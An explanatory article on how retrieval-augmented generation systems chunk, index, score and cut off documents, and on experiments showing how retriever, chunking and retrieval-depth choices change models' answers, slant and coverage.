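# How retrieval choices shape what AI systems conclude, and how to audit them

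## How retrieval decides what a model reads

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search engine picks a few passages from a collection of documents, and a language model uses them to answer a question. Engineers adopted the method because a model alone has no information about events after its training and, as Es, James and colleagues note in *Ragas* (2023), has trouble memorising facts that rarely appear in its training text. Companies now use it on news feeds, internal research and regulatory filings.

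A retrieval-augmented model sees very little of the collection it draws on, called the corpus. A large corpus can hold a hundred million passages, and a typical system gives the model between five and fifty. *Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026), a study from JPMorgan Chase, gives an example in which an analyst asks a research assistant about a recent central-bank announcement. The assistant answers from the policy statement and the lead wire story. The model never receives the central bank's updated economic projections, the press-conference transcript, the recorded dissents or analysts' commentary, although all of them are in the same corpus. The answer reads well and agrees with its sources, but the analyst can't tell from it that the dissents exist. They could have dropped out at any of several steps.

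### Cutting and indexing the documents

Before the analyst asks anything, software cuts every document into chunks, the pieces that the system will later retrieve as units. According to OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide, the company's hosted search uses chunks of 800 tokens by default (a token is a word or part of a word), and each chunk shares 400 tokens with the next. Amazon's competing service, Bedrock, defaults to chunks of about 300 tokens and keeps sentences whole, according to AWS's *How content chunking works for knowledge bases*. If the developer specifies nothing, AWS applies an overlap of 20%. A press-conference transcript of 10,000 tokens would become 24 chunks under OpenAI's default and about 42 under Amazon's.

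Bedrock can also split a text where the meaning shifts between sentences, or search small chunks and then give the model the larger chunks that contain them. Developers can choose among these schemes, but those who accept the default leave the choice to the vendor. Developers cannot change the chunking strategy on Bedrock after they connect the data source.

The software then builds an index. A keyword index lists, for each word, the chunks that contain it. An embedding index stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each chunk. A neural network computes the embeddings so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The developer or the vendor picks the network and the length of the list. In an older OpenAI interface, the default was 256 numbers per chunk.

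### Scoring, cutting off and packing

The system may rewrite a question before searching. In OpenAI's guide, a polite request for the height of the main office building becomes "primary office building height". A developer can also filter out documents, for instance by date, before the system scores any. The person asking seldom sees the rewritten query or the filters.

The retriever then scores the chunks against the query. The standard keyword method is BM25, a formula that grew out of research in the 1970s and 1980s. For each query word w it computes a weight for rarity, multiplies it by a measure of how often the word occurs in the chunk, and adds up the results:

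score = Σ IDF(w) × f(w) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(w) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg)]

Here f(w) is the number of times word w occurs in the chunk, L is the chunk's length, and Lavg is the average chunk length. The constant k₁, usually between 1.2 and 2, limits the credit for repetition, and b, usually 0.75, sets the penalty for long chunks. The rarity weight IDF(w) is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where n of the N chunks contain the word. In a corpus of a million chunks, a word found in 100 of them has a weight of about 9.2, and a word found in half of them has a weight of about 0.7. A chunk that shares no words with the query scores zero, even if it is relevant.

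Embedding search can find relevant text that shares no words with the query. The system computes an embedding for the query as well as for each chunk, then ranks chunks by how closely their embeddings point in the same direction as the query's. OpenAI's guide compares three sentences against the question "When did we go to the moon?" The sentence that dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 has no words in common with the question but has the highest semantic similarity, 65%. A sentence about eating a moon cake has the most words in common and the lowest semantic similarity, 28%.

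Embeddings also limit which documents a system can retrieve. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that, for any fixed embedding length, there are sets of documents that no query can return together as the top results. The proof covers systems that store a single embedding per text, and it does not predict which real questions will fail. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs ranking tasks on which single embeddings must grow exponentially in size, while systems that store several embeddings per text need only polynomial size. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes documents that cannot be the nearest neighbour of any query. Such a document can still rank second or fifth, so how much this matters depends on how many results the system keeps.

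Many systems run both searches and merge the two rankings. OpenAI lets the developer set the weight of each. On Bedrock, AWS picks the search strategy unless the developer overrides it.

The retriever then makes the top-k cut, returning the k best-scoring chunks and dropping the rest. OpenAI's search returns at most 10 chunks by default, and developers can raise the limit to 50. Bedrock returns up to five, according to AWS's *Configure and customize queries for managed knowledge bases*. Some systems also set a minimum score, which can shorten the list further. Five chunks of 300 tokens come to roughly two pages of text. If the policy statement and four versions of the wire story fill the five places, the retriever drops the sixth-ranked chunk, which records the dissents.

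A reranker may then reorder the results. It is usually a slower model that processes the question and each chunk together, so the system runs it only on a shortlist. If the shortlist has fifty entries, the reranker can move the dissents up from fortieth place, but it cannot recover a chunk that never made the shortlist, a limit that Joshi and colleagues stress. The developer usually sets the length of the shortlist, and the vendor often supplies the reranker.

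Finally, the system puts the remaining chunks in the prompt, along with the question and the developer's instructions. Their order and quantity also matter. Es and colleagues cite evidence that models make less use of information in the middle of a long context, so a passage can reach the prompt without affecting the answer. The model then writes its reply, often with citations. Even the developer may not see all the text the model was given. OpenAI's *File search* guide says the tool returns citations by default but search results only on request.

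### Agents that run their own searches

In the systems described so far, a fixed program runs one search per question. In the agentic variant, the language model runs the searches itself. It writes a query, reads the results, and repeats this until it answers or reaches a limit the developer has set. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (Igbekele and Daramola, 2026) lists several such designs, including parallel searches, routing, and loops in which one step evaluates the output of another.

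The developer still controls the chunks, the index and usually k. The model now chooses how to word the queries, how many to run and when to stop, and these choices can differ between two runs of the same question. Repeated searching can widen the evidence considerably, since each query produces its own ranking and the model receives the top results from all of them. But the model bases later queries on earlier results. For example, a passage saying that two members voted against the decision would naturally lead to a query about their reasons, but if the passage ranks too low for the first search to return it, the model may have nothing to prompt that query.

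### Recall, precision, prevalence and elusion

Lawyers faced a version of this problem earlier. In a large lawsuit, each side must hand over the relevant documents from collections too big for anyone to read. In technology-assisted review, software learns from human labels to find those documents. There too, a program selects a small part of a large collection, people act on the selection, and almost nobody looks at the rest.

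Four measures describe how well a search selects documents. Suppose a corpus holds 1,000,000 documents, 10,000 of them relevant, and a search retrieves 50,000.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Retrieved set | 8,000 | 42,000 | 50,000 |
| Excluded pool | 2,000 | 948,000 | 950,000 |
| Whole corpus | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

- **Recall** is the share of all relevant documents that the search retrieved: 8,000 / 10,000 = 80%.
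- **Precision** is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant: 8,000 / 50,000 = 16%.
- **Prevalence**, which lawyers also call richness, is the share of the whole corpus that is relevant: 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 1%.
- **Elusion** is the share of the excluded pool that is relevant: 2,000 / 950,000, or about 0.21%. Lawyers call this pool the null set or discard pile.

The search missed a fifth of the relevant documents, yet its elusion is only 0.21%, mainly because relevant documents were rare to begin with. Grossman and Cormack (2020) point out in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* that a review that finds nothing can still report an elusion of 1%. An empty search of this corpus would produce exactly that figure. To interpret elusion, one also needs the number of relevant documents found and the size of the excluded pool, which turns the percentage into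 a count of missed documents.

Questions to a retrieval-augmented model often have far fewer relevant passages than a lawsuit has relevant documents, which makes elusion look even better. Suppose 20 chunks in a million are relevant to the central-bank question, and the top ten include 8 of them. Precision is 80%, recall is 40%, and elusion is about 0.001%. With k at 10, recall could not have exceeded 50% even if all ten chunks had been relevant.

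Losses also compound from step to step. Grossman and Cormack work through a legal review in which a keyword filter, the learning software and the human reviewers each catch 70% of the relevant documents they are given, so the whole process catches only 34%. Similarly, if a shortlist contains 80% of the relevant chunks and the cut after reranking keeps 80% of those, the model receives 64% of them.

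All of this assumes that somebody knows which documents are relevant. Grossman and Cormack report that when one competent team marks documents as relevant, a second team will agree on no more than about 70% of them. The 2,000 missed documents are even harder to count, because an auditor cannot work out their number from the retrieved set alone and has to look in the excluded pool.

### Coverage and faithfulness

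Coverage is how much of the relevant evidence in the corpus reached the model. Faithfulness is how well the retrieved passages support the model's answer. The answer about the central bank has high faithfulness and low coverage. The reverse occurs when a model receives all the relevant evidence but gives a figure that the evidence doesn't support.

Coverage is similar to recall, but recall counts every relevant passage equally, which can mislead. Missing a fifth copy of the wire story lowers recall as much as missing the dissents, but only the dissents would have changed the answer. A material omission is a missed passage that would have changed the answer.

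The automatic scores that developers commonly use measure faithfulness and leave coverage out. Ragas, the tool that Es and colleagues introduced, originally had three scores, and a language model does most of the judging:

- For faithfulness, it splits the answer into separate statements and checks each against the retrieved passages. The score is the number of supported statements divided by the total.
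- For answer relevance, it writes several questions that the answer might be answering. The score is their average embedding similarity to the real question.
- For context relevance, it extracts the sentences in the retrieved passages that help answer the question. The score is their number divided by the number of sentences retrieved.

The formulas use only the question, the retrieved passages and the answer, so they omit the passages that retrieval excluded. If the central-bank answer makes six statements and the wire story supports all six, faithfulness is 1.0, whether or not the corpus contains the dissents. Better coverage can lower context relevance. If 8 of 10 retrieved sentences are useful, the score is 0.8. Adding a 20-sentence chunk of the transcript with three useful sentences about the dissents lowers it to 11 / 30, or 0.37.

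Es and colleagues compared Ragas scores with human judgements. In pairwise comparisons, the scores matched the annotators' choices 95% of the time on faithfulness, 78% on answer relevance and 70% on context relevance. The test used 50 Wikipedia pages, with questions written to be answerable from each page's introduction. The researchers created worse contexts by adding less relevant sentences, so they tested whether Ragas detects irrelevant material but not whether it detects missing information.

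*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) uses more statistical methods but also can't assess passages that the retriever did not return. It trains small judge models on synthetic questions and answers, then uses about 150 or more human-labelled examples to correct for the judges' errors and calculate confidence intervals. The judges rate whether a returned passage is relevant, whether the answer is faithful to it and whether the answer addresses the question. A narrow interval around those ratings doesn't show whether the retriever missed relevant passages. The training data also excluded synthetic questions for which the retriever did not rank the source passage first, so the judges learned from cases in which search had worked.

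A faithfulness score is still a reasonable way to look for invented claims, which are a serious fault. But developers go wrong when they take a high score as evidence that the answer is complete. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) separates faithfulness from correctness for a similar reason, since an answer can faithfully repeat a wrong passage.

Ragas later added a score called *Context Recall*, which its documentation defines as the share of claims in a reference answer that the retrieved passages support. The newer tool *ragR* (2026) includes the same measure and also needs a reference answer for every question. The score can expose a retrieval failure only if the person who wrote the reference answer knew about the missing evidence. If the reference answer omits the dissents, a search that misses them can still score 1.0. The judging can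 also be wrong. In the documentation's own example, a passage stating only that Paris is the capital of France gets full marks as support for the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Live systems normally have no reference answer for a question a user has just typed.

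## Experiments that change the retriever

Researchers can build test collections in which they know both the answer and the documents that support it. They can then ask the same model the same questions, change what the search step returns, and compare the results. Some experiments compare the model's final answers, while others compare only the document rankings. A ranking can change without affecting the answer, so experiments that compare only rankings are weaker evidence that retrieval changes conclusions.

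### The same agent with two retrievers

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared retrievers on questions from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that are hard to research but have short answers that are easy to check. A question might list five characteristics of a person and ask who it is. Agents usually attempt these questions on the live web, where pages and search engines keep changing, so a better score could come from the model or from the search. *BrowseComp-Plus* replaced the web with a fixed corpus of 100,195 documents.

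To find the evidence, they gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked for web pages that supported each clue. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the results. They marked the text that justified each clue and confirmed that the documents together were enough to answer the question. This left 830 questions, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents each. To make the search difficult, the team added pages that Google returned for simpler parts of each question.

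Each agent could search repeatedly, and each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. The team ran every agent once with BM25, the keyword formula, and once with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding model. Recall here is the share of the verified evidence documents that the agent retrieved over all its searches.

| Agent's model | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, embeddings | Recall, BM25 | Recall, embeddings |
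|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 61.7% | 79.0% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 56.6% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 22.8% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 23.0% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 16.4% | 36.9% |

Every agent did better with embeddings than with BM25. GPT-5 answered about 118 more of the 830 questions correctly, a gain of 14 points, with a margin of error of roughly five points. With BM25, it ran slightly more searches per question (23.2 against 21.7) but still retrieved less of the evidence.

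The team also skipped the search and gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents for each question, which raised its accuracy to 93.5%. Annotators reviewed the remaining errors and confirmed that the documents contained the answers. Most of GPT-4.1's failures with BM25 therefore came from the search, which includes the agent's choices of what to query and when to stop.

The weaker models' stated confidence would have given users little warning of these failures. Chen and colleagues asked each agent how confident it was and measured the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy. GPT-4.1 with BM25 was right 15% of the time and had a gap of 69 percentage points, which means it was far too confident. GPT-5's gap was 13.5 points with BM25 and 9.1 with embeddings.

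The advantage of embeddings depends partly on the corpus, and it shrank when the team added general web pages, bringing the total to about 9.8 million documents. The accuracy of a smaller agent, Qwen3-32B, fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with embeddings and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. The questions' indirect descriptions also suit embeddings. With the full question as the query, BM25's top five results included 1.2% of the evidence documents, compared with 14.5% for the embedding model. The gap could shrink or reverse on questions that contain an exact name or case number.

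### Agents that search the raw files

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, removed the retriever, so their agents had no embeddings, index or top-k cut. The agents instead searched the BrowseComp-Plus corpus with command-line tools, mainly grep, which lists every line containing a given piece of text. They could chain searches, open a file at the matching line and write short scripts.

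With Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy rose from 69.0% with the embedding retriever to 80.0% with the command line, and the cost of the full run fell from $1,440 to $1,016. This comparison isolates the retriever's effect less well than the one between BM25 and embeddings, because the command-line agent ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which has its own prompts and its own way of managing a long session.

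A second comparison used a smaller model, GPT-5.4 nano, in a much simpler program. On a sample of 100 questions, the agent answered 45% correctly with the embedding retriever and 61% when it could only run grep and read files, with about the same number of tool calls. With so few questions, a 16-point gap is only slightly larger than chance would plausibly produce. With the full command line, accuracy reached 73%, but the agent made about twice as many calls. Some of the gain probably comes from reading further into the documents. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents as well as search with embeddings, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

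In the GPT-5.4 nano runs, the command-line agent did better than the agent with the embedding retriever, even though it reached an average of only 28% of the documents that contained the answer, compared with 57%. Counting retrieved documents would have ranked the two agents in the wrong order. Li and colleagues looked at the 176 questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly with the command line but not with the retriever. The retriever had returned none of the answer documents for 34 of these questions, some for 83, and all for 59. They attribute the difference to what the agents did after reaching a useful document, such as searching within it for a name and then looking for that name elsewhere.

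Exact search takes more tool calls and becomes less accurate as the corpus grows. When the team doubled the corpus to 200,000 documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed 87 tool calls per question instead of 39, and accuracy on a sample of 100 questions dropped by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 runs hit the limit on tool calls. Company archives are often larger still. The paper also reports wide margins over other systems on multi-step questions and document ranking, but those systems used different models, so the margins do not isolate the effect of the search method. The results are from May 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

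### How a slant in the passages reaches the answer

BrowseComp-Plus questions have one right answer. Many questions have several defensible ones, and the retriever can affect which of them the model gives.

*Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) studies this with two sets of questions. One asks for a well-known person, such as a famous athlete who broke several records, and either a man or a woman would be a correct answer. The other asks the model to choose between a liberal and a conservative statement on a policy such as the minimum wage. The researchers scored both the model's answers and the retrieved documents from −1 (all men, or all liberal) to +1 (all women, or all conservative), with 0 for an even split. Because both kinds of answer are acceptable, the score measures slant separately from factual error.

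They then proposed a simple equation for the slant of the whole system:

R = s × E + L + ε

R is the slant of the answers, E is the slant of the retrieved documents, and L is the slant of the model's answers without documents. The sensitivity s measures how much of a change in the documents' slant carries through to the answers, and ε covers everything else, such as irrelevant documents. If s is 0.6, shifting the documents' slant by 0.5 towards the conservative side shifts the answers' slant by 0.3 in the same direction.

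To test the equation, the team retrained a small embedding model into many versions with different slants. For each topic, they picked 20 versions and connected each to six language models, always retrieving a single document. The slant of the answers rose roughly linearly with the slant of the documents for all six models, although the slopes differed. The answers followed the documents' slant closely on gender and less closely on politics.

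A balanced retriever did not produce balanced answers. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, scored −0.81 on the political questions without retrieval and −0.47 with the original embedding model, whose own score was −0.43. On gender, all six models needed a retriever that returned clearly more documents about women (a score of +0.32 to +0.38) before their answers were balanced. The embedding model, with 109 million parameters, could offset the slant of a model thousands of times its size.

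These changes barely affected scores on ordinary retrieval tests. Kim and colleagues measured how relevant the top result was on BEIR, a standard benchmark. The original embedding model scored 0.526, and the versions that balanced the answers scored between 0.481 and 0.528. A developer comparing the scores of most of these models could not have told that their answers leaned differently.

Real systems retrieve more than one passage. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the equation to the top two, three and five passages by giving each position in the list its own weight:

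R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + L + ε

In this equation, the order of the passages matters as well as the mix. Suppose the first position has a weight of 0.4, the second has a weight of 0.2, and the model's own slant is −0.3. A conservative passage followed by a liberal one gives 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Reversing the order gives −0.4 + 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5.

The team split the documents into two groups and set the probability that each position would hold a document from one group or the other, rather than retraining a retriever. They ran four open models of seven to nine billion parameters on every combination in a grid of these probabilities. They fitted the equation's weights on some of the combinations and tested it on the rest. By their count, the equation predicted the slant in 17 of 24 settings, which covered the four models, two topics and three list lengths.

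On political questions, the equation explained between 90% and 99% of the variation in the answers' slant. It did worst for Gemma 2 9B on gender with five passages, where it explained 40%. This may be partly because Gemma often refused to answer those questions, and a refusal counts as zero slant. The weights also differed between models, so anyone using the equation would have to fit it again for each one. On politics, Llama and Gemma gave most weight to the first passages, while Qwen spread it more evenly. Some weights in the five-passage gender tests were negative, meaning that a passage in that position pushed the answers slightly against its own slant.

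Retrieval could increase or reduce a model's slant. Llama 3.1 8B had almost no gender slant without documents (−0.07). The retriever returned mostly documents about men, and with one passage the model's score fell to −0.80, the same as the retriever's. On politics, where the corpus was balanced, one passage moved the same model's score from −0.72 to −0.30. Zhao and colleagues told the models to choose the best answer "based on the CONTEXT", which probably made them follow the passages more closely than an open question would.

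In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) changed the document collection and then the retriever. Their questions often lack the information needed to answer them. In one, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say which of them was the secretary. The only justified reply is that nobody can tell. The researchers measured bias as the percentage of stereotyped replies minus the percentage that went against the stereotype.

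Qwen2.5-72B scored −0.5 on gender questions without retrieval, 12.2 when the collection held only stereotyped sentences, and 0.8 when the collection held only sentences that reversed the stereotypes. All 16 models moved towards the stereotype when they retrieved from the stereotyped collection. The effect was much smaller when the question itself contained the answer.

Changing the retriever over one mixed collection had a less consistent effect. GPT-3.5 scored 5.2 without retrieval, 9.8 and 11.3 with two embedding retrievers, and 17.4 with BM25, even though BM25 returned the smallest share of stereotyped sentences (46%, against 49% and 59% for the others). So the share of slanted passages alone did not predict the answers, contrary to a simple reading of the linear equation. Of the 15 results on the ambiguous questions, only the one for GPT-3.5 with BM25 had a confidence interval clear of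 the no-retrieval baseline. Zhang and colleagues have strong evidence that the collection matters, but much weaker evidence about the choice of retriever.

Wu and Saxena (2025) found in *Epistemic Bias Injection* that even truthful passages, if they cover only one side of an issue, can crowd out the other side and steer the answer. Checking the facts in each passage would not reveal the problem.

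### Passages that rank higher because the model expects them

The experiments that follow measured only the ranking. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested whether an embedding retriever gives higher scores to passages that contain the answer it already associates with a question. Because the language models underlying these retrievers learn many facts in training, a retriever could match passages against a remembered answer as well as against the question.

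The test starts with a simple fact that has a subject, a relation and an object, such as the citizenship of Mukul Roy. The expected answer is India, and the researchers took an alternative, Bulgaria, from the answers to other citizenship questions. The test then has three steps.

1. The researchers measure how strongly the retriever's underlying model expects India. They give it the words "Mukul Roy is a citizen of" and calculate log p(India) − log p(Bulgaria), where p is the probability that the model assigns to each word as the continuation. A score of 0 means that the two are equally likely, and a score of 2.3 means that India is ten times as likely. No search takes place in this step.
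2. They ask the retriever to score two sentences against the question about Roy's citizenship. One sentence gives Roy's citizenship as India and the other as Bulgaria. The sentences differ in a single word, so any difference in score comes from that word.
3. They repeat the comparison with a harder pair. One sentence states that Roy died in India, which has the expected word but does not address the question. The other gives Roy's citizenship as Bulgaria, which does address it.

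The researchers did this with eight retrievers, from DPR (2020) to two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding (2025), using 1,000 examples for each. They then checked whether a stronger expectation in the first step went with a larger score advantage for the passage containing the expected answer.

Expectation correlated with the score differences for all eight retrievers. When only the answer differed, the correlations ranged from 0.21 for DPR to 0.52 for the smaller Qwen3 model. When the expected answer appeared in a sentence about the wrong relation, they ranged from 0.13 to 0.30. These correlations are modest. Expectation accounts for about 27% of the variation in the score differences at 0.52, and less than 2% at 0.13.

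The direct preferences are more striking. In the first comparison, a retriever without this bias would pick the expected answer half the time, but DPR picked it 62.5% of the time and the larger Qwen3 model 94.6%. In the second, a retriever that followed the question would never pick the sentence about the wrong relation, but DPR picked it in 37% of cases and the larger Qwen3 model in 65%. The Qwen3 figure rose to 75% among the half of the examples with the strongest expectations.

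Users mostly need retrieval when the corpus holds something the model does not already know, so a retriever's preference for familiar answers could hurt them, even though here it favored the true answer, India, over Bulgaria. If a central bank has a new governor, a retriever that learned the old governor's name could rank outdated articles above current ones. Avigad and colleagues also used existing passages to test questions with several correct answers, and found that the retrievers ranked evidence for the familiar answer higher.

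The passages in the main experiment are single sentences made from templates, while real passages are longer and mention many people and places. The researchers also kept only answers that the model treats as a single token, and only examples in which the model already favoured the expected answer. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often the bias occurs in ordinary searches. The researchers did not pass the rankings to a model, so the experiment also does not measure how often the bias would change an answer.

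### Rankings that shift with the wording of the query

The person asking also influences the ranking. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested five embedding retrievers and BM25 on about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles on each story. A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of queries. The queries in each pair covered the same story from the same angle, but one sounded left-leaning and the other right-leaning. For example, one asked whether a higher minimum wage is a fair way to reduce inequality, and the other asked whether it would distribute job losses unfairly.

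The researchers scored each query by subtracting the number of left-leaning articles in the top ten from the number of right-leaning ones and dividing by ten. All six retrievers returned articles that leaned slightly towards the query's side. The average gap between the scores of paired queries was 0.023 to 0.045, which is like replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in one of every four to nine top-ten lists.

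The embedding retrievers showed similar gaps on real questions from Reddit. The effect is consistent but small. If the equation from Kim and colleagues applied here, a gap of 0.045 in the articles would move the answers by at most about 0.045 on a scale from −1 to +1. An agent that words each new query based on earlier slanted results might build up a larger effect, but this experiment ran only one search per query.

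In a second test, on dialect, Tang and colleagues rewrote 4,999 patients' questions from a medical website with features of African American Language. Each of six retrievers had to find the doctor's original reply among 112,165 replies. A retriever scored 1 if it ranked that reply first, 1/2 if second, 1/10 if tenth, and so on. All six scored lower on the rewritten questions, by 0.023 to 0.051 on average.

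The gaps were mostly larger on questions patients wrote themselves, from 0.034 to 0.091, but the two groups of patients also asked about different things. The artificial rewriting added some errors, which probably inflated the first set of gaps. A lower rank can push the doctor's reply below the top-k cut.

### Whether rewriting the query helps

Rewriting the query before the search might remove some of these effects. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested rewriting against four other known biases: embedding retrievers tend to score documents higher when they are short, repeat the query's exact words, put the answer near the beginning, or mention the main name many times.

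The researchers used pairs of documents that both contained the answer and differed in only one of these features. They tested 200 pairs per feature on six retrievers and measured each bias with a t-statistic, which divides the average score difference by its standard error:

t = average difference / (standard deviation / √number of pairs)

With the original queries, the average absolute t-statistic was 8.72, and 21 of the 24 combinations of retriever and feature showed a significant bias. When a language model rephrased the queries, the average fell 54% to 4.02, and 13 remained significant.

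Part of that improvement was illusory, because the t-statistic also falls when scores become noisier. With 200 pairs, an average difference of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20, t is about 7.1. If only the standard deviation doubles, t drops to about 3.5, although the retriever still favours the same documents by the same average amount. So Goyal and colleagues also measured how closely the scores tracked each feature. After rewriting, the scores tracked document length 10% less closely, but they tracked repetition about twice as closely and the position of the answer more than four times as closely.

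A harder test combined the biases. In each of 250 pairs, one document had all four attractive features but no answer, and the other had the answer surrounded by unrelated text. Three retrievers chose the document with the answer in 0%, 0.8% and 2.0% of pairs. Rewriting the query raised only the last figure, to 3.6%.

Another method, HyDE, did better. It asks a language model to write an imaginary passage that answers the question, then searches for documents similar to it. With HyDE, the three retrievers chose correctly in 2.8%, 4.0% and 20% of pairs. HyDE weakened the link between scores and document length but strengthened the link between scores and repetition. It also makes the search depend on the model's guess at the answer, which could strengthen the tendency that Avigad and colleagues measured. The best result, 26%, came after the researchers gave the language model extra training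 on the source document for each pair. To do this in practice, a developer would have to know which document was relevant before running the search.

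## Experiments that change chunking and retrieval depth

Researchers have also kept the documents and the questions the same and changed the chunking, the retrieval depth (k), or both.

### How chunking can reverse an answer

In an invented example, a shop's returns policy says, "Customers may return any item within 30 days for a full refund." The next sentence makes an exception, "Custom orders are final." The software splits the page between the two sentences, so the rule ends one chunk and the exception starts the next. A customer then asks for a refund on an engraved ring ordered two weeks ago.

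The retriever ranks the rule first because, like the question, it is about refunds and time limits. The exception mentions neither and comes fourth, behind chunks about postage and processing times. If k is 3, the model receives the rule without the exception and wrongly answers that the customer can have a refund. That answer would still get a perfect faithfulness score because the retrieved rule supports it. Raising k to 4 adds the exception, and the model answers that the customer can't have a refund. If the chunk boundary had fallen one sentence later, the exception would have been in the same chunk as the rule, and the model would have received both even with k at 1.

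A filter on chunk length can also delete the exception. Some systems discard very short chunks before indexing, so that a stray page number doesn't take one of the k places from a useful passage. If "Custom orders are final" is the last line of the page, it may end up alone in a chunk of about five tokens. The filter would then remove it from the index, and raising k would not retrieve it.

Chunking can also separate the exception from its heading. Suppose the policy's heading "Custom orders" is followed by "These items are final." If the heading stays in the previous chunk, the exception's chunk doesn't show which items it covers. The retriever is then less likely to return that chunk for a question about a ring, and a model that does receive it may not apply the exception.

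*Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026) includes a real boundary of this kind. Section 112(1) of the German Civil Code lets a minor with permission to run a business make the contracts that the business requires. The next sentence excludes transactions that need a family court's approval. A language model used to set the chunk boundaries put one between these two sentences. The researchers' system would still retrieve both, because it looks up the whole section after finding any part of it, but a system that passes only the chunk to the model would leave them separated. On 525 everyday legal questions, chunks that followed the code's own sections and subsections had the highest recall.

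Retrieving both the rule and the exception doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of how well models apply written policies, found that models often apply an exception because a phrase resembles its condition, even when the context shows that the exception doesn't apply. In the shop example, a model might refuse a refund on an ordinary ring because the customer mentioned custom gift wrapping.

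Some filters target repetition instead of length. Berdyugina, Cohen and Rioual (2026), in *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering*, used the names of people, places and organisations to identify redundant chunks. Removing these chunks cut the index by about 25% to 36%, and retrieval quality stayed close to the baseline. But such a filter could remove a rare exception, which often contains the same names as its rule, and an average score can hide that loss.

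The best evidence on lost headings comes from Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*. They asked questions about research papers and identified each paper only by its first author's surname or a few words of its title. Five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered each question twice, once with the question's full pool of 11 papers in the prompt and once with three paragraphs retrieved from that pool. The models wrongly refused 24% to 40% of the answerable questions when given the paragraphs, and 13% to 18% when given the full papers.

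Adding the titles and abstracts back to the retrieved paragraphs raised the scores of four of the five models, although none matched its full-paper score. The test had only 38 answerable questions, so the results for individual models are rough. Another 12 questions were unanswerable, and refusing those was correct. Averaging over all 50 questions made the two methods look about equal and hid the wrongful refusals.

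### Fifty-six runs on 500 questions

Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured losses at each step of a simple system. The corpus was 20,958 paragraphs from SQuAD, a reading test whose questions have short answers in a known paragraph. Muthyam ran the same 500 questions 56 times, varying the chunk size, the retrieval depth and the use of a reranker in 32 runs, and replacing some of the retrieved chunks with random ones in the other 24.

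The software split the paragraphs into non-overlapping chunks and dropped any chunk of about 20 tokens or fewer. Muthyam then checked whether each answer was still in the index. With 80-token chunks, the answers to 23 of the 500 questions were missing from the index before any search took place. The number fell to 14 with 100-token chunks, 9 with 120 and 3 with 140.

Smaller chunks lose more because they create more boundaries, which can split an answer, and more short remainders for the filter to delete. Splitting a 170-token paragraph into 80-token chunks leaves a 10-token remainder, which the filter removes. With 140-token chunks, the remainder is 30 tokens and survives. A 150-token paragraph would have the opposite result, so larger chunks reduce losses on average but do not protect every passage.

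Muthyam scored the answers with F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the words in the model's answer that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. If the reference is "July 1969" and the model writes "in July 1969", P is 2/3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.8. The table gives averages over all chunk sizes.

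| Chunks retrieved | Right source found | Answer text in the prompt | F1 | Average input |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.726 | 0.699 | 0.510 | 242 tokens |
| 3 | 0.778 | 0.749 | 0.540 | 341 tokens |
| 4 | 0.807 | 0.778 | 0.474 | 425 tokens |
| 5 | 0.834 | 0.796 | 0.426 | 470 tokens |

Increasing the number of retrieved chunks from two to five made the prompt more likely to contain the answer, but the model's responses got worse beyond three chunks. Muthyam suggests that the extra text distracted the model or pushed the prompt past its length limit.

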